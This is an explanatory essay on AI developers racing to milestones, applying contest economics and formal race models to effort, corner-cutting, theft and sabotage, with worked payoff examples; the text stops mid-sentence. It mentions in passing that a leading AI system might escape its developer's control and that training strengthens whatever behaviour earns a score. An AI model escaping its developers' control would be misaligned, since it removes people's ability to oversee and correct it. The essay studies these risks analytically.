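# Competition and sabotage among AI developers racing to a milestone

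## What the race, the prize and sabotage are

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence often describe their work as a race. Economists use the more general term "contest" for a situation in which competitors spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize that depends on relative performance. Promotions, lawsuits and wars are examples. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, also lists patent races, which are probably the most similar older case to the AI race. A milestone race is a contest won by whoever first reaches a stated level of AI capability.

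Since only relative performance counts, a competitor can improve its chances by getting faster or by making the others slower. Sabotage is a deliberate act that lowers a rival's performance or delays its progress.

### Training runs and milestones

Developers compete largely through training runs. A training run is one execution of the process that produces or updates an AI model. Training uses examples to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it and hold what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers refine the model in later stages with methods such as reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that receives a high score more frequent.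 For a mathematics problem, the score can record whether the answer was right.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that, as of February 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, staff and computing power. Most of that money is spent whether or not the system beats its rivals, so the economists' definition fits. The expense also makes a training run an obvious target for sabotage, because a fault that goes unnoticed for two weeks can waste two weeks of computing on all the chips involved.

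The milestone with the most definite company target dates is an automated AI researcher, a system that could do much of the work of improving AI. The technology news outlet The Information has called it a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached a preliminary stage, an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said it was aiming for the full automated researcher by March 2028. The intern is a set of AI agents, which are AI models that take actions over many steps, usually with tools. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

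Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more distant milestone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that.

These milestones have no clear finish line and no judge. OpenAI used its own measurements to declare that it had achieved its research intern milestone, and it reported in the same publication that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. A competitor could accept all of those numbers and still deny that OpenAI had reached the milestone. So being first may in practice mean being first to convince customers, investors or a defence ministry, which is somewhat different from being first to build the system.

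### What the winner expects to gain

For a company, the expected prize is mostly commercial. The developer with the best system hopes to win customers, and investors who expect future profits will pay more for a share of the company. Researchers may prefer to work where the strongest models are. These gains reinforce one another because revenue and investment pay for the next training run. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the fear of losing commercial leadership to a rival as the industry's own objection to slowing down.

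For a state, the prize is security. The extreme version is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who expect such an advantage. They argue that AGI would automate most labour, including research, so a country that had it would pull ahead economically and technologically and could turn that lead into military superiority.

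Incentives in a race depend on the prize spread, the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets. If winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 4, the spread is 6. Dropping the loser's payoff to −10 raises the spread to 20, even though the winner still gets 10. Fear of losing therefore motivates a competitor just as hope of winning does, and much of the talk about an AI race, especially between the United States and China, is about that fear.

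### Four kinds of conduct

People use "racing" to mean several things, which hurt different people and would take different measures to stop. Suppose two restaurants are about to open on the same street, and whichever opens first will get most of the regular customers.

One owner pays her builders to work weekends. Economists call this kind of harder work "effort". It costs her money and may be bad for her builders, but it doesn't affect her competitor's building site. An AI developer that buys more chips or hires more engineers is also increasing its effort.

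Corner-cutting means going faster by skipping safety work, without interfering with the rival. A business does this when it opens without waiting for the fire inspection, and an AI developer might do it by releasing a model before testing is finished. The danger falls largely on outsiders. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one participant traced severe harm scenarios to corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy. Bengio and colleagues use "race to the bottom" for the case where competition makes everyone cut precautions step by step.

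Suppose instead that one of them photographs the other's recipe book. This is an example of taking a rival's work. AI developers can do this through espionage, such as copying a model's weights, which gives the thief the model itself. They can also do it through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and may require only ordinary paid access. (Developers also routinely distill their own models; the dispute is about distilling someone else's.) The victim loses its lead, but its model still works as well as before.

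Finally, sabotage is phoning the supplier in the competitor's name to cancel its order for ovens. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a similar real case from the 1890s. John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. This reduced rivals' sales without helping anyone sell cash registers faster. In AI development, the equivalent would be corrupting a rival's training data or crashing its training run.

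Sabotage and theft are not always treated as separate categories. Chowdhury and Gürtler include the Watergate burglary, a theft of information from a political opponent, among their examples of sabotage. In the AI case, there is good reason to separate them because they affect the race differently. If three developers are racing, one that steals a model improves only its own position, whereas one that wrecks a competitor's training run also helps the third developer. The two also require different defences, since protecting a secret is different from detecting tampering with data.

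Sabotage is also hard to identify because it depends on motive. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish it from nastiness and punishment because a saboteur expects to benefit materially from the victim's loss. An engineer who destroys a colleague's experiment out of spite does the same damage, but his act is not evidence that a prize for coming first produces sabotage. Outsiders usually learn that a training run was ruined long before they learn the motive, if they ever learn it.

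### Four levels of competition

Competition in AI development takes place at four levels. At the lowest, people or teams inside one company compete for promotion, bonuses or computing power. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Microsoft's former system of ranking employees against each other. According to one engineer's account in the press, people under that system would "openly sabotage other people's efforts", partly by withholding information. In AI development itself, the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024, accusing him of interfering with model training.

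Companies compete with each other for the commercial prize. States also compete, and some analysts expect them to deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. At the fourth level, the contestants are AI agents or training runs. Several agents may work on the same task, or a developer may train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. The prize is a high score or survival into the next version. Winning it can change the contestant, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score.

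The common definition of a contest justifies asking the same question at all four levels, but the answers may differ. An employer sets the prize spread for its staff, can narrow it, and can dismiss a saboteur. Courts do some of this between companies. War has no contest designer, as Chowdhury and Gürtler note, and rivalry between states over AI largely lacks one too. An experiment in which students sabotage each other for a cash prize is therefore evidence about people facing a large prize spread and a small penalty. Applying it to a company requires arguing that the company's managers also expect a small penalty, and applying it to a language model requires considerably more argument. One of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also distinguished between levels, expecting winner-take-all pressure to push firms into releasing harmful models, as had happened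 in the car and chemical industries, but feeling "less certain about the situation at the international level".

### Whether one winner takes everything

All this matters more if the winner gets most of the prize. It might, because an automated AI researcher could help build a better one, which could then build a better one again. A lead of a few months would then grow, where an ordinary lead would shrink. Writers call the fast version of this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast was reportedly influential in US policy circles, wrote that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind".

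Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a developer dominate its rivals. They point out that a developer at level 30 of AI capability might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29, in which case being first is worth little without a large lead. A large lead is hard to get if returns to extra computing power and data diminish and followers can learn from the leader's models by distillation. Followers can also steal the models. On a five-step security scale, where the top step means withstanding a determined effort by a well-resourced state, they placed AI companies at two or three in 2025. Because the prize is so valuable, a state that saw itself about to lose for good could also sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres, and the leader might never collect the prize.

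Some people also doubt the military advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Present AI markets do not look winner-take-all. Bengio and colleagues list twelve example language systems from twelve different developers, so many companies that lost the race to earlier milestones stayed in business. This is decent evidence about the commercial prize so far but weak evidence about AGI, because the argument for a single winner is that feedback will be much stronger by then. Whether one developer wins depends mainly on whether its lead grows faster than rivals erode it through copying, theft and imitation. Nobody has measured either rate for AGI, because it does not exist yet.

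The race may also have no winner, because the leading system may escape its developer's control. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the game theory, gives a condition under which each side would rather pause if the other does. Let W be the value of winning, D the badness of losing control, and q the probability that the leading developer loses control. If a joint pause is worth zero to each side, building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

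But a competitor acts on the prize it expects, so a mistaken belief in a winner-take-all race can create the incentive by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs for two states, in which only the order of the numbers matters. The first column of figures reflects the view of those who favour racing, and the second reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own view that the prize is smaller and the danger greater.

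| What a state and its rival do | Payoff, believing in the prize | Payoff, doubting it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

A believer does better by racing, whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0). A doubter gains nothing by racing if the rival holds back. But if the rival races, the doubter gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it may race merely because it thinks the other side believes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, and warned that acting as if there were one could start it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* similarly presents a model in which states race more readily when certain that superintelligence is possible, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions under which a pause is rational.

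Some people with influence over the outcome speak as if they believe in the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out to refute a position that includes slowing rivals. A state that accepts this position has reason to avoid anything that slows its own AI development, and equal reason to slow everyone else's.

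## Why a prize for coming first makes sabotage pay

Economists worked out this incentive while studying salaries. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills don't. They concluded that the president's salary is a prize that makes the people below him work harder for years in the hope of winning it. Such prizes also suit an employer who can see which of two people did better but would find it expensive to measure how much each produced.

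In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) described a drawback of paying employees by rank, which is that each gains when colleagues do badly. Personnel managers often argued that fairly equal pay reduces disharmony, and Lazear showed that their argument has merit, at least where employers reward people by comparing them.

### Effort and sabotage between two teams

Suppose two AI teams, A and B, compete for one prize. Each team's output is its own effort, minus the sabotage it suffers, plus luck:

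output of A = A's effort − B's sabotage + A's luck

The same equation holds for B with the letters swapped. The team with the higher output wins, however small the margin. Since only the difference between the outputs matters, a unit of effort that raises A's output by one helps A as much as a unit of sabotage that lowers B's by one.

The value of an extra unit depends on how likely the contest is to be close. If luck varies widely, one more unit will rarely change the result. Economists measure this with the density of luck at a tie, which is roughly how much one extra unit raises an evenly matched team's chance of winning. If each team's luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −25 and +25, the density is 0.02, so an extra unit adds two percentage points. With a prize spread of 500, those two points are worth 10.

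A team that wants the largest expected gain adds effort until the next unit would cost more than it brings in, and does the same with sabotage. The cost of the next unit is the marginal cost, so there are two conditions:

marginal cost of effort = density of luck at a tie × prize spread

marginal cost of sabotage = density of luck at a tie × prize spread

Lazear and Rosen derived the condition for effort. Adding Lazear's later idea to their model gives the condition for sabotage, which Chowdhury and Gürtler state in a more general form.

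Suppose e units of effort cost e²/2 and s units of sabotage cost s². The marginal costs are then e and 2s, and setting each equal to 10 gives 10 units of effort and 5 of sabotage. If the spread doubles to 1,000, the team puts in 20 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) uses a version with three contestants, in which sabotage also costs more than effort because saboteurs have to hide what they are doing. Effort in that version is 7/24 of the spread and sabotage is 1/12, so doubling the spread also doubles both. Laboratory and sports studies mostly find more sabotage when the spread is larger.

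In the two-team example, sabotage gains neither team anything. Each team works hard enough to produce 10, loses 5 to the other's sabotage, and still has an even chance of winning. If both abstained, each would save 25 in costs and its expected output would double. But a team that abstained alone would have only about a 40 per cent chance of winning, and would lose more in expected winnings than the 25 it saved. In other models, contestants who expect sabotage also work less, which Chowdhury and Gürtler call a discouragement effect.

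Lazear and Rosen noted that contests are "feasible only when chance is a significant factor". When luck matters too little, there may be no pair of fixed choices that neither team wants to change. For example, a density of 0.1 and a spread of 100 also multiply to 10, so they seem to give 10 units of effort and 5 of sabotage. But the effort and sabotage together cost 75, while an even chance of winning 100 is worth only 50, so a team would do better to do nothing.

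The density also falls as one team pulls ahead. In the example, a lead of 25 units halves it to 0.01, so the next unit of effort or sabotage is worth half as much to either team. The incentives to work and to sabotage are therefore both strongest in a close race, and a policy that helps a trailing team catch up may increase both.

### Why a fixed fine weakens as the prize grows

Now suppose that each unit of sabotage carries an expected penalty of t, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The marginal cost of sabotage becomes 2s + t. Setting this equal to 10 gives

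s = (10 − t)/2

In this model, a penalty of 4 on sabotage cuts it from 5 units to 3, and a penalty of 10 stops it. Neither penalty reduces effort, which stays at 10.

If the spread doubles, the formula becomes s = (20 − t)/2. A penalty of 10, which used to stop sabotage, now leaves 5 units of it, the same amount as the original spread produced with no penalty. Stopping it again takes a penalty of 20. In general, the threshold equals the density times the spread, so it rises in proportion to the prize. If a saboteur has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the fine would have to be 100 per unit of sabotage before the doubling and 200 after it. This calculation leaves open whether anyone could detect sabotage of AI development often enough to reach such a threshold.

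Conscience and fear for one's reputation can play the same part as t. A manager who would feel ashamed to damage a rival's work for a gain of 10 might still do it for 20. So companies that behave decently in ordinary markets might not do so in a race they thought would decide everything.

Penalties can also grow with the prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that in many contests the harshest available punishment is to take away the prize, so a larger prize automatically means a larger punishment. In the example, a 4 per cent chance of disqualification for each unit of sabotage would remove the incentive at any spread, because the saboteur would lose as much by risking the prize as it gained by improving its odds. They also describe a result that giving the confiscated prize to another contestant helps, since a team that behaves well may then receive it. Confiscation is hard to apply to AI,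 however. A court might fine the developer of the first automated AI researcher, but it would be much harder to take away what the developer had learned by building it.

### A race to a milestone

The two-team contest compares outputs at the end of a fixed period, whereas a milestone race ends when the first team reaches the milestone. A simple model of such a race gives each team a chance of winning equal to its speed divided by the sum of all the teams' speeds. The formula is exact if each team's chance of succeeding in a given week, if it hasn't yet succeeded, is proportional to its speed and stays constant from week to week.

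Two equally fast teams each have a 1/2 chance of coming first. If one doubles its own speed, its chance becomes 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. If it halves its rival's speed instead, its chance becomes 1/(1 + 1/2), which is also 2/3. With five equally fast teams, doubling one's own speed raises the chance from 1/5 to 2/6, or 1/3, but halving one rival's speed raises it only to 1/4.5, or 2/9.

| Equal teams in the race | Chance at the start | After doubling own speed | After halving one rival's speed |
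|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 11% |

A saboteur shares the benefit with the target's other rivals. When one of five teams loses half its speed, its chance of winning drops by about nine percentage points, and the other four teams each gain about two points. The saboteur puts in all the effort and takes all the risk for a quarter of the gain. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) makes this argument about lobbying, where each lobby would prefer that another lobby carry out the sabotage, and calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

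There are a dozen or so developers of advanced AI, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the formula depends on their speeds as well as their number. Suppose two developers each have a 45 per cent chance of reaching a milestone first and ten others have 1 per cent each. For one of the front-runners, halving the other's speed raises its chance to 58 per cent, while doubling its own raises it to 62. The incentive for sabotage is therefore nearly the same as in a race between two developers. Konrad's argument is also little reassurance about a race between the United States and China.

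The benefit of sabotage also depends on whether it hits one rival or all of them. Halving every rival's speed helps a team as much as doubling its own, however many rivals there are. A developer that corrupted software or a dataset that all the others relied on would therefore avoid most of the dilution that comes with having more rivals. *Sabotage in Tournaments* models this kind of attack, in which each contestant's sabotage lowers everyone else's output. *How many winners are good to have?* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2008) similarly uses a model in which the number of contestants, within limits, affects neither effort nor sabotage.

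Sabotage also delays the milestone. If each of two teams halves the other's speed, the first arrival takes twice as long on average. Economists usually count this as a loss because they assume that the contestants are producing something useful. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage can be beneficial when the effort is wasteful, since fear of sabotage may discourage that effort. Someone who thinks that developers are approaching superintelligence too fast could similarly argue that the delay is a benefit, but would have to weigh it against any damage the sabotage did.

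### Why the leader is the usual target

When rivals differ in speed, a saboteur gains more by attacking the fastest, because there is more speed to destroy. Suppose team A has a speed of 1, team B a speed of 4 and team C a speed of 1. A's chance of winning is 1/6, or 17 per cent. Halving B's speed raises A's chance to 25 per cent, but halving C's raises it only to 18 per cent.

The calculation assumes that it is as easy to halve a fast team's speed as a slow one's. If an attack instead removed half a unit of speed from either rival, A's chance would rise to 18 per cent whichever rival it attacked. In a contest judged on output, however, the leader can be the better target even then. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster 2006) shows this for three or more contestants who know each other's abilities. A contestant must beat every rival to win. One who overtakes the strongest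 rival will probably have beaten the weak ones already, so removing a unit of the strongest rival's output often decides the contest. Removing a unit from a weak rival is more often useless, because the strong one would have won anyway.

The most able contestant attracts the most sabotage, which pulls the chances of winning closer together. In the simplest version of Münster's model, the chances become equal and luck decides the winner, as long as abilities don't differ so much that some contestants drop out of the mutual sabotage. The most able may even decline to enter because they expect to be the main targets, which leaves the prize to the less able.

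The leader is not always the main target. Münster finds that contestants direct more sabotage at "easy victims", so a developer with poor security might attract attacks that a better-protected leader would not. He also notes that in an earlier model, where the harm from one saboteur depends on what the others do, the strongest contestant need not suffer most. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe models in which contestants eliminate weak rivals early, or in which one team attacks the weakest member of another because that reduces the whole team's output with the least effort.

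A contestant can also avoid attack by hiding its strength. In the models that Chowdhury and Gürtler survey, contestants in a long contest may hold back early to avoid taking a visible lead. Chowdhury and Gürtler think keeping intermediate results secret may be the most important remedy, because contestants can't single out the leader if they don't know who is ahead, and because secrecy restores the incentive to work hard at the start. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that announces progress towards a milestone may attract investors but also make itself a target for sabotage by its rivals.

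### Changing the prize

Lazear's remedy was to narrow the gap between winning and losing. If the spread in the first example falls from 500 to 250, sabotage drops from 5 to 2.5 units, but effort also drops, from 10 to 5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the output. Suppose each unit is worth 30 to the contest's organiser. If sabotage were impossible, the best spread would be 1,500, because each team would then put in 30 units of effort and the last unit would cost what it was worth. With sabotage possible, the same spread leads each team to put in 30 units of effort and 15 of sabotage, so a team's expected output is worth 450 but costs 675 to produce. The spread that leaves the largest surplus of value over cost is then 500. This also cuts effort by two-thirds, which the organiser accepts because sabotage would otherwise consume the gains.

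In *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview*, Amegashie (2013) describes a less gradual trade-off in his own model. Contestants don't sabotage each other when the prize is below a certain level, and above that level, a larger prize increases only sabotage. Cutting an excessive prize back to that level would reduce sabotage without reducing productive effort.

A more radical remedy is to stop comparing the teams and pay every team that meets a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen showed that trying to beat a standard gives the same incentive to work as trying to beat another player. In the running example, each team still puts in 10 units of effort when the standard is 10 and the bonus is 500, because one more unit raises its chance of meeting the standard by the same two percentage points. Sabotage falls to zero because a team gains nothing from a rival's failure.

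In theory, then, this remedy does not reduce effort, but it requires the organiser to measure output and to know roughly what is achievable. In the example, a standard of 60 would lead both teams to do nothing, because the effort needed for even a small chance of reaching it would outweigh the bonus. A contest avoids this problem because the contestants set the standard for each other. The need to know what is achievable seems a serious objection in the case of AI, because it is hard to predict what systems will be able to do in two years. The organiser must also be able to pay everyone if they all succeed. Finally, the remedy works only if the bonus replaces the reward for being first. If a government paid every developer that met a safety or capability standard, but the first to arrive still captured the market, the incentive to sabotage would remain.

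An organiser with a limited budget could divide a fixed prize among all teams that reach the milestone by a deadline. A team would then gain nothing by delaying a rival a few weeks, but it would still gain by stopping the rival altogether. Suppose two teams each have an even chance of reaching the milestone and the prize is 500. Each team can expect 187.5, since it sometimes has to share. If it makes its rival's success impossible, it can expect 250. Paying the full prize to every successful team would remove that incentive. Either arrangement reduces effort, because teams earn nothing extra for finishing well before the deadline. Some people would welcome that in a race where haste is itself a danger.

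Awarding more prizes may not reduce sabotage. In the model in *How many winners are good to have?*, the share of contestants who win a prize changes neither effort nor sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss a contest in which everyone but the last receives a prize, which shifts sabotage towards the weakest contestants because the others want to make sure that somebody else comes last. This would protect the ablest contestants, which may be what the organiser cares about.

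The teams could also merge. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) studies two people who are paid only if their joint project succeeds. If the employer fixes the payments in advance, each helps the other as much as possible, because each earns money from the other's success. The drawback is free-riding, since each person bears the full burden of his own effort but receives only part of what it produces. If two of the teams in the example shared equally in output worth 30 per unit, a team would receive 15 for every extra unit it produced and would supply 15 units of effort, half the efficient amount. That is still more effort than the contest with a spread of 500 produces, and neither team would sabotage the other. With five teams, each would supply 6 units.

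Bose and colleagues also show that sabotage can return if the employer settles the payments only after seeing how capable each member is. Each member can then gain by making the other less productive, because the employer will rely more on the saboteur and pay him more. Their example is a scientist on a drug-discovery team who withholds findings from a colleague. Promising equal pay removes the motive, even if the amount is left open, and tends to benefit the employer when sabotage could do a lot of harm and the members' abilities do not differ too much. Partners in a joint AI project who put off deciding how to divide the benefits would have a similar reason to withhold information from each other.

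Some measures against sabotage keep the contestants apart instead of changing the prize. Amegashie repeats Lazear's observation that before its break-up, AT&T usually chose its president from a subsidiary, because candidates who worked together at head office seemed to sabotage each other more. He also reports Lazear's worry that aggressive people may fill the top ranks where promotion depends on winning, in which case bonuses for a manager's own results are safer than prizes for beating colleagues. Separating contestants often also prevents them from helping each other.

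### Known payoffs, rational teams and no retaliation

All these results assume that teams know the prize, the costs and how much an attack would improve their chances. Nobody knows what the first AGI would be worth, but the equations work just as well with a developer's guess. Uncertainty about the attack itself can deter sabotage, though, because a team that can't tell whether a corrupted dataset would delay its rival by a day or three months may reasonably decide that the attack isn't worth the risk.

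The teams in these models also care only about their expected gain, and they calculate it correctly. Real teams may be more or less scrupulous. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that sabotage is more attractive to people who feel envy when others do better, because damaging a rival also relieves the envy. An AI developer also consists of many people, and an engineer who has to carry out the attack may refuse or tell someone.

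Most of the models also have a guaranteed winner. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that a patent race may have none. An AI race may have none either, because every developer may fail or the winning system may escape control. Chowdhury and Gürtler also wrote in 2015 that economists had not yet studied defensive measures against sabotage. If a rival can easily restore a damaged training run from a backup, the saboteur gains much less than the formula for speeds implies.

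Perhaps the largest omission from the examples above is retaliation. The teams choose once and at the same time, so a victim cannot hit back. If the same teams meet repeatedly and can identify a saboteur, the fear of revenge acts as an extra penalty and can deter the first attack. But Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that retaliation may provoke more retaliation and escalate. Fear of revenge deters a team only if it expects its rivals to remain able to retaliate. A developer or state that believed the next milestone would put it permanently beyond its rivals' reach would have less to fear from them, and the one-off model would describe its position fairly well.

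## Formal models of the AI race

General contest theory usually assumes the prize is worth winning. Models built for AI add the possibility that the winner's system causes a disaster, and they assume that guarding against one takes time or money that could have gone into speed. Each team must therefore decide how much danger to accept for a better chance of coming first. In most of these models, teams can neglect safety but can't attack each other, so the models can explain why a race might be dangerous but not when sabotage would occur. In one partial exception, a team can slow a competitor down as punishment.

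### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

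The maximum ability, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is 1, the largest possible gap in ability between two teams equals the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

Unlike ordinary contestants, teams also care who succeeds. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the same as the prize spread, since it is the difference in value between a team's own safe success and a rival's.

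Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but it also adds danger to the victories the team would have had anyway. These effects balance when

safety = µ/(e × number of teams)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead instead, and equals the lead divided by e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, because the second team would undercut anything higher. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster when µ is 1.

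| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the risk. More teams usually increase it too, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

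In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Secrecy can therefore make the race safer, as well as hiding the leader from saboteurs. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder building trust, which they suggest as a way to reduce enmity. They also suggest merging teams and favouring research in which risk-taking gains little.

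*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model to companies. Its examples of a disaster include lasting damage to critical infrastructure, whereas a disaster in the original model destroys all the value of the AI.

### Where regulation helps and where it hurts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of steps. A safe developer needs W steps to finish, while an unsafe one works s times as fast and needs W/s. Developers share a small income from intermediate products at every step, and the first to finish takes a large prize. Safe developers pay for their precautions, and unsafe ones risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a population of 100 developers, each tends to copy those that earn more. Researchers have since tested a version of the model with human participants.

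When the race is short, the prize matters much more than the income from products along the way. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps, so the prize is worth 100 per step, while products bring in 4. If small sums such as product income are ignored, two safe developers earn an average of 50 each per step. Unsafe developers are assumed to be 1.5 times as fast but to have a 60 per cent chance of a setback. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize sooner and averages 60 after allowing for setbacks, while the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers average 30 each. Each developer therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

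The outcome changes with the probability of a setback. Being safe is better for everyone when this probability exceeds 1 − 1/s, but developers imitate safe behaviour only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, those boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent:

- Below 33 per cent, developers are unsafe and earn more on average than if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone, and regulation does harm there.
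- Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers are unsafe although all would gain from safety. Regulation helps in this dilemma zone.
- Above 78 per cent, developers are safe without being told, so regulation changes nothing.

The innovation zone is hard to accept as a guide to AI policy. It treats a 30 per cent risk of disaster as acceptable because it includes only the developers' own gains and losses. The results also hold when the participants share the damage, but much of the damage from a real AI disaster would fall on people outside the race.

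In a short race, starting safely and then copying the other developer's last move doesn't help, because the copier falls behind at the first step and never catches up. Taking away an unsafe developer's income for each step at which it is caught doesn't help either, because that income is tiny compared with the prize. In a very long race, income along the way matters more than the prize, and both safe and copying developers can do well.

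### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" (the paper's term) but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

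In their model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

A firm may have reason to race even when the expected value of winning is negative. Suppose AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200, and otherwise brings the winner 100. The expected value of winning is then 60 − 80, or −20. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still faces an expected loss of 80, whereas one that stays in with a one-in-ten chance of winning expects to lose only 74. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that firms would still race "because other firms are racing" and a catastrophe would affect them anyway.

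The cutoff depends on assumptions about the prize and the danger, so the model alone doesn't determine whether today's dozen or so developers are above it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer but reduces the risk only below the cutoff, so restricting computing power could make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. A firm that convincingly commits to caution can also lead its rivals to slow down, as could a public project that put safety first.

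*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible although they expect to lose by doing so. Even the risk of an existential catastrophe doesn't restrain them if they would all share the loss. Legal liability might restrain them in this model, because it puts part of the loss on the firm that deploys the unsafe system.

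### Two countries choosing whether to accelerate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduced the problem to two countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, but a baseline country facing an accelerating one has a chance x, where x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

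Acceleration is the better choice, whatever the other country does, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in a country's expected winnings from accelerating alone. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The increase is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the danger reduces winnings by 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would each get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

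If the danger takes 30 from each country's payoff, neither country wants to accelerate alone. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable. Once one country accelerates, both lose the full 30, so the other avoids none of that loss by holding back. The countries therefore have to trust each other, and Abraham and colleagues argue that this requires ways to verify what each is doing.

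In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly and earn something in every round until AGI arrives. If they commit themselves to one pace from the start, restraint is stable when

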